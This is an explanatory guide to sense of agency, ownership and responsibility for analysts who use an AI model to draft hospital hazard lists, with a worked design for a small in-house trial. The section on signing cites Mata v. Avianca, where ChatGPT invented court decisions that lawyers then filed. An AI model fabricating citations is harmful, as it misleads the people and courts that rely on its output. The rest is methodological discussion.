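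More ownership isn't always better. Chi and colleagues mention the IKEA effect, in which people value a product more because they assembled it, whatever its quality. An analyst can be reluctant to drop a weak item for the same reason.

### What different professions count as theirs

Half of the 18 writers in the study by Carrera and colleagues were professionals. The non-professionals mostly tied ownership to ideas, and felt that a text was theirs as long as the AI expanded on what they had given it. Professionals put more weight on style and wording. One suggested that ownership might depend on how many of the AI's words a writer had left unchanged.

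What writers care about in their text may depend more on the tool and the kind of writing than on whether they are professionals. Carrera and colleagues gave people one of three versions of the same writing tool, and those whose version looked like a chat partner paid more attention to ideas. They also cite a study by Reza and colleagues in which academic writers valued their ideas and creative writers their language. A hazard analyst is probably closer to the academics, and can leave much of the wording to the model as long as the judgement about causes and harms is their own.

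Qualitative researchers, who analyse interviews by attaching short labels called codes to passages of text, care about who makes the final decision. In *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 16 of them to rank three ways of working. Seven put coding without AI first, five preferred to have AI propose codes that they could accept or reject, and four preferred to code first and have AI review the result. Seven ranked that last option lowest, and one explained, "I do not want the AI to check my work."

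This is awkward for the order of work recommended earlier, in which the analyst writes a list and then shows it to the model, because some analysts will feel that the model is marking their work. But one researcher who liked to code first said it made her feel she owned more of the results, so the order need not be the problem. It may help to ask the model for areas the list doesn't cover instead of asking whether the list is right. The interviews recorded preferences and did not test which order gives better codes.

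In the study by Wang and Pushkarna, eight people from the researchers' own institution tried a tool that asks questions and displays its assumptions before it generates anything. They rated its effect on their sense of agency and ownership from 1 to 5, where 3 means no change. The two creative professionals rated the effect on agency nearly as high as the five AI professionals did (3.72 against 3.85), but rated the effect on ownership much lower (2.75 against 3.78). One of the two missed being able to supply their own visual work, and the other disliked interruptions. With only two people in one group, this supports a hypothesis at most, but it is another example of agency and ownership differing.

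### Signing, and who gets the blame

The US case *Mata v. Avianca* illustrates formal responsibility. One lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it made up several court decisions. A colleague signed the resulting document without checking the decisions. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, based on a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The colleague was therefore responsible for the research even though he had done none of it. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

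A hospital analyst is not bound by that rule. Their duty depends on their contract, the hospital's policies and local law. Before sending the list, they should find out whether they, the head of department or both must answer for it.

Onlookers may see responsibility differently. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read one of three versions of a legal decision that turned out badly because the process gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, AI only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, AI recommended an outcome with reasons, which the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

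| Average rating (1–7) | AI searches | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision seemed to be the reviewer's own | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer seemed to be in control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer is responsible | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI is responsible | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Judged responsibility dropped by more than a point between the first version and the second, although the reviewer in the second could still reject everything the AI proposed, roughly as someone with a list of candidates can.

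The participants rated a fictional person's ownership, so their ratings are not evidence of how real reviewers feel. The texts described who held authority and who could step in, so participants may largely have been repeating what they had read. The three versions differed in the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. The participants were not legal experts, and Liu and Li did not measure legal liability.

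If a failure missing from the list harms a patient, some colleagues might accept "the AI didn't suggest it" as an excuse, but the analyst would still be answerable for the document they signed. The analyst can prevent this misunderstanding by explaining in the document how they used the AI. Respondents in the survey by Wei and colleagues feared that a bare "made with AI" label would erase their contribution, and those cautiously open to disclosure preferred to explain how they had used AI. Two sentences are enough for the hazard list: "An AI model proposed twelve possible failures. I kept nine, two of them reworded, rejected three, and added one that it had missed."

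### Three questions for every item

Before sending the list, the analyst can ask a colleague to take the committee's role. For each item, the colleague asks why it is there, what would justify removing it and what the analyst rejected. The analyst answers without opening the model. The answers below are invented.

| Item | Why is it there? | What would remove it? | What was rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
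| Lost connection duplicates an order | In the trial copy, two orders reached the pharmacy after the cable went back in | The same test producing one order after a software update | A claim that orders vanish, because the test lost none |
| Similar drug names in a menu | The two names sit next to each other on the order screen | A menu that separates them | Two more pairs of names, now merged into this item |
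| No review of night-time orders | No pharmacist works from midnight to six, and nurses can act on unreviewed orders | A night pharmacist, or software that holds the order | The wording "staff shortages", as too vague to act on |
| Staff ignore warnings | The model suggested it and it sounded likely | No answer | Nothing |

The first three items can go to the committee. The fourth may well be a real hazard, but the analyst cannot defend it yet. Rewriting it in their own words would make it feel more like theirs without making it easier to defend. They could count the warnings the trial copy produces for twenty ordinary orders, and ask a ward that already uses the software how often doctors dismiss its warnings. If there is no time for this, the item goes to the committee as an open one.

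A confident speaker can invent a reason on the spot, so the colleague should ask to see the evidence for one or two items. No experiment has tested the three questions, but they check whether the person knows each item and made a real choice about it. Someone who had only spent a long time on the list could still answer yes to "does this feel like your work?" At two minutes an item, the exercise takes twenty minutes.

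If the head of department signs, they need a shorter version of the same conversation. They can ask about every item that could kill a patient and two others picked at random. An item that neither the analyst nor the head can explain should not go out under either name.

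## Measuring load and agency in one's own team

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that employs twelve analysts, and their manager wants to know whether they should write their own list of possible failures before seeing the model's suggestions. No published experiment answers this question for hazard lists. The analysts can test it themselves if each spends two mornings on it.

### Setting up the trial

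The task should resemble ordinary work and have a definite end. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) avoided open-ended tasks because people can stop whenever they like and put speed before quality. A hazard list is open-ended, so the manager sets a limit of 90 minutes and asks participants to cover every stage of the process. The trial needs two systems of similar size, because nobody can assess the same one afresh a second time. The manager uses the software for ordering blood tests and the software for sending discharge letters.

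Next, the manager settles what counts as a good result. Two people who know both systems, and who will not take part, write an answer key listing the real failures in each. Suppose they find 18 per system. If an analyst later proposes a failure that isn't in the key, the two judge it without knowing who proposed it or how that person worked. The negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues used a similar key, and to test it, two experts independently scored 100 people's answers. They agreed almost perfectly on each person's total score but less well on single points, so a team should trust totals more than individual verdicts.

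The manager also saves the model's candidates beforehand, so that everyone who assesses a system gets the same 20. Fourteen are sound and six are false, and the list omits four of the 18 real failures. These errors and gaps test each analyst's actual control. The analysts should know that the lists contain errors, and nothing from the trial should reach a committee unchecked.

Each analyst works both ways, once with their own list first and once with the suggestions first. The manager draws names to fill four groups of three:

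| Group | First morning | Second morning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Own list first, blood tests | Suggestions first, discharge letters |
| B | Own list first, discharge letters | Suggestions first, blood tests |
| C | Suggestions first, blood tests | Own list first, discharge letters |
| D | Suggestions first, discharge letters | Own list first, blood tests |

Without this balance, the effects of practice, tiredness or an easier system could be mistaken for an effect of the method. Even with it, an analyst who wrote their own list on the first morning may do the same in their head on the second, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

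The decision rule is the last thing to settle beforehand. For example, the team might decide to adopt "own list first" if analysts miss fewer real failures, accept no more false ones and need at most 20 extra minutes. If someone chooses the rule afterwards, they can pick whichever measure favours the method they already liked. With eight independent measures, each with a 5% risk of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

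### What to record

| Record | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | Total time, including the analyst's own list, divided by 20 | Cost, and signs of rushing |
| Share accepted | Sound and false candidates counted separately | Judgement, as distinct from readiness to accept |
| Sound items missed | Failures in the key but not in the final list | The error that could harm a patient |
| Workload | NASA-TLX, straight after the session | Whether people could keep working this way |
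| Decision agency and ownership | Three statements each, straight after the session | Two feelings that can move separately |
| Unaided defence | An interview two days later, without the list or the model | What the person understood |

The overall share of suggestions accepted isn't very useful. An analyst who keeps 15 of the 20 candidates may have kept all 14 sound ones and one false one, or nine sound ones and all six false ones. Missed failures also need to be split by cause. Rejecting a real failure that the model suggested is an error of judgement, while missing one of the four that the model left out means the analyst didn't search far enough.

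For the defence, a colleague who doesn't know which method the analyst used picks four items at random from the analyst's list. For each item, the analyst explains the cause, the harm, the evidence and what would justify removing it, and earns a point for each sound answer, up to 16. The defence should have no time limit. The written test by Ma and colleagues was open-book, and 35% to 44% of each group ran out of time, so the scores reflect the quality of the material and writing speed as well as understanding.

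The manager should keep the results of anyone who gives up halfway, because people may give up on the worse method more often. Someone else should collect the ratings and remove the names, because analysts who expect the manager to read their ratings will probably agree with a statement like "I felt responsible for this list."

### Wording the questions

These statements are adapted from the ones Ma and colleagues used. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

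| Measure | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision agency | I had control over how I worked through this hazard list. |
| Decision agency | I could decide which suggestions to use, change or ignore. |
| Decision agency | The tool limited my control over the work. (reversed) |
| Ownership | This hazard list feels like my own work. |
| Ownership | I feel responsible for what this list contains. |
| Ownership | This list reflects my own reasoning. |

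Subtracting a rating from 8 reverses it. Someone who answers 6, 5 and 2 to the agency statements, with the third reversed, scores (6 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 5.7. Without the reversal, the score would be about 4.3, near the middle of the scale, even though the person felt free.

The NASA-TLX can cause the same mistake, because good performance scores low on the official form. Teams often make their own seven-point version, such as the one in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which asks "How mentally demanding was the task?" If 7 means "very successful" on the performance question, the team needs to reverse that answer before averaging the scores.

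People may also interpret a question differently from how it was meant. An analyst asked "How much control did you feel you had?" could take it to mean control over the suggestions, the final list, the morning's schedule or the hazards in the discharge software. (In the workshops by Govers and colleagues, the question concerned the AI system under assessment, not the team's own work.) If analysts answer about the hazards, a method that helps them find more failures could lower their ratings by making the software seem less manageable, even though they had more say over the list.

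Before the trial, the manager can ask two colleagues to put each question in their own words and say what would have changed their answer. If one talks about the tool and the other about the software, the question needs rewriting.

### How far to trust the ratings

Reported effort may not rise and fall with time and errors. Kuo and colleagues point out that someone may work excessively hard to keep errors low under high demand, so a low error rate doesn't rule out a heavy load. If effort and time both fall while missed failures rise, people are probably checking less.

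Asking people to predict their workload is no substitute for measuring it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people found AI-assisted tasks more mentally demanding than they had expected. They underestimated three of the five workload items, though the average of all five did not differ reliably from their forecast.

People also use rating scales very differently. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) lists the NASA-TLX scores of 18 people who had done the same kind of task. Their averages ran from 2.3 to 11.3 on a scale up to 21. If one of these people used method A and another used method B, the difference between their scores would not show which method was more demanding. The main reason for having everyone work both ways is that comparing each analyst with themselves removes most of this variation.

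Researchers disagree about whether to keep the weighting step of the NASA-TLX. Kuo and colleagues report that most now skip it, because it takes time and has no clear benefit. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends the step, arguing that the weights show what made the work demanding for each person and that modern software makes weighting easy. A small team can skip it but should look at mental demand separately, because a three-point rise on that scale adds only half a point to the unweighted average of all six.

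Germane load is the hardest kind to interpret, and since Sweller no longer counts it separately, a team shouldn't add it to the others. A high rating might mean that the analyst was learning, or that they were struggling with a confusing list. The unaided defence is better evidence of understanding than any rating of effort.

Having an AI model fill in the questionnaire could help a team spot a clumsy form before the trial, but not choose between two methods. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people each do one of three computer tasks, such as drafting emails, and had AI agents predict the workload scores. The best predictions correlated well with people's ratings, at up to 0.83. But each task had a more complex version and a badly presented one, and in two of the three tasks the agents disagreed with people about which was harder. A team choosing between two methods needs to get that kind of comparison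 right.

### Binding, second tasks and brain recordings

Researchers widely use intentional binding, often with the clock task described earlier, but dispute what it measures. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) reviews studies in which binding matched people's own ratings of agency and others in which the link was weak or absent.

In one set of experiments, people played farmers who learned by trial and error how long to wait before pressing a key to harvest a crop. A tone followed each press, and people estimated the gap between the two. Binding, the tendency to judge this gap as shorter than it is, fell as they settled on a waiting time, but only when the feedback was lenient and the tone was unrelated to the task. When the tone arrived together with the feedback, binding did not fall. An earlier study found stronger binding in expert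 pianists than in non-musicians, so practice can apparently raise or lower binding. If binding fell between an analyst's first and tenth hazard list, the drop alone would not show whether the analyst had lost control or got used to the work.

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had 46 students move a cursor to press a virtual button that triggered a tone, either alone, with another person or with a computer that pulled their hand towards its own target. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a person and −2.24 with the computer. They also estimated the gap between press and tone, where a shorter estimate means stronger binding. The average estimate did not differ reliably between the three conditions, even though hardly anyone felt in control with the computer. In the human pairs, students who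 felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who didn't, by 0.82 standard deviations. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the action and its result are. A predictable AI tool could therefore produce strong binding in someone who felt they had no say.

Another indirect method is to give people a second task, such as responding to a sound, and treat slow responses as a sign that the main task is demanding. Kuo and colleagues note that the second task can itself add to the load. They also find no consensus on which bodily signals, such as pupil size or heart activity, are most reliable.

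Measures of agency that don't rely on self-report are rare in research on technology that extends human abilities. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, screened 434 articles for studies of agency in tools that support thinking. None met their criteria, so they widened the search to related technology, such as virtual reality and devices that move a user's muscles. Only two of the 27 papers they included used objective measures: one used binding and the other used brain recordings. Most of the rest relied on questionnaires or interviews.

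Villa and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people playing a card game for points. Before one part of the game, the researchers told people that an AI system would sharpen their visual processing with inaudible sounds. No such system existed. Villa and colleagues conclude that merely believing in AI help lowered the sense of agency, but their evidence for this is weak:

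- Nobody asked the players how much agency they felt, so nothing ties the signal to the feeling in this experiment.
- The results report less power in two frequency bands, alpha and low beta, when people believed they had *no* help. Part of the discussion describes the opposite.
- An earlier study that the paper cites linked more power in these bands to more agency. If that link holds here, the reported results would mean that people felt more agency with the pretend AI.
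- Attention, mental load and tiredness also affect these signals. Turning over a winning card changed alpha power about ten times as much as the belief about AI did.

A hospital team has no reason to buy electrodes, and a well-worded question answered ten minutes after the work is better evidence.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan a trial for 80% *power* at the 5% level, so it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if one exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

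Suppose two groups of n people use different methods, and d is the true difference in standard deviations. The difference between the two group averages then varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n). It has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as reliable at the 5% level. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to

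n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

A team would need about 128 people per group (15.7 / 0.35²) to detect the 0.35 difference in reported effort between the two sheets that Ma and colleagues tested. It would need about 296 per group, or nearly 600 in all, to detect their 0.23 difference in ownership between a sheet and plain chat. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

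A trial needs far fewer people if everyone works both ways. If d is the average difference between the two methods, measured in standard deviations of each person's difference, then n = 2.8² / d² ≈ 7.8 / d². Detecting a difference of 0.35 takes about 64 people. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for very small groups, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. With twelve people, the 1.96 and 0.84 that add up to 2.8 become 2.20 and 0.88, and the smallest difference the trial can detect with 80% power is 3.08 / √12, or about 0.9.

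That is a large effect. If the true difference were 0.35, a team testing twelve people would miss it about four times out of five. When the team did detect it, they would overestimate its size, because with twelve people only an observed difference of at least 0.64 is statistically significant. A team this small that finds "no significant difference in ownership" has therefore learned almost nothing about whether ownership differs.

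### What twelve people can still learn

The trial can still detect large differences, which are the most worth acting on. Suppose the twelve analysts miss 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, −1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 more real failures when they see the suggestions first than when they make their own list first. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation 1.13, so the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations. The standard error is 1.13 / √12 = 0.33, and the 95% interval is 1.0 ± 2.20 × 0.33, or roughly 0.3 to 1.7 failures. If false acceptances didn't rise and the extra time was 12 minutes, the result meets the decision rule and the team adopts "own list first".

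Suppose ownership was also 0.3 points higher, with an interval from 0.4 lower to 1.0 higher. The true difference could be a small loss or a substantial gain, so the team shouldn't claim that the new way makes people feel more ownership of the work.

Counting how many analysts did better with each method needs even less arithmetic. If the methods were equally good, each analyst would be as likely to do better with one as with the other, leaving aside ties. Ten or more out of twelve would then do better with the same method only about 4% of the time. In a team of six, all six would have to do better with the same method for the result to be about as unlikely. In a team of four, even a unanimous result would happen by chance one time in eight.

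Planted errors can be informative without any comparison. If five of the twelve analysts accept a false candidate that would send a repair team to the wrong system, the way of working needs fixing, whatever the exact acceptance rate. If none accept it, the result is weaker evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

An analyst who works alone can run the same trial by pairing similar screens or stages of a process and tossing a coin to assign the methods within each pair. Thirty pairs are enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, though the result applies only to that analyst. A colleague should score the lists, because the analyst will usually have hoped for a particular result.

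The twelve can repeat the trial with the next two systems, using the same questions and the same kind of key, and combine the results. The manager should look first at the failures that most people missed under both methods. For example, if nobody noticed that discharge letters stop going out when a ward clerk is on leave, changing the order of work won't help, and the team should ask a ward clerk next time.
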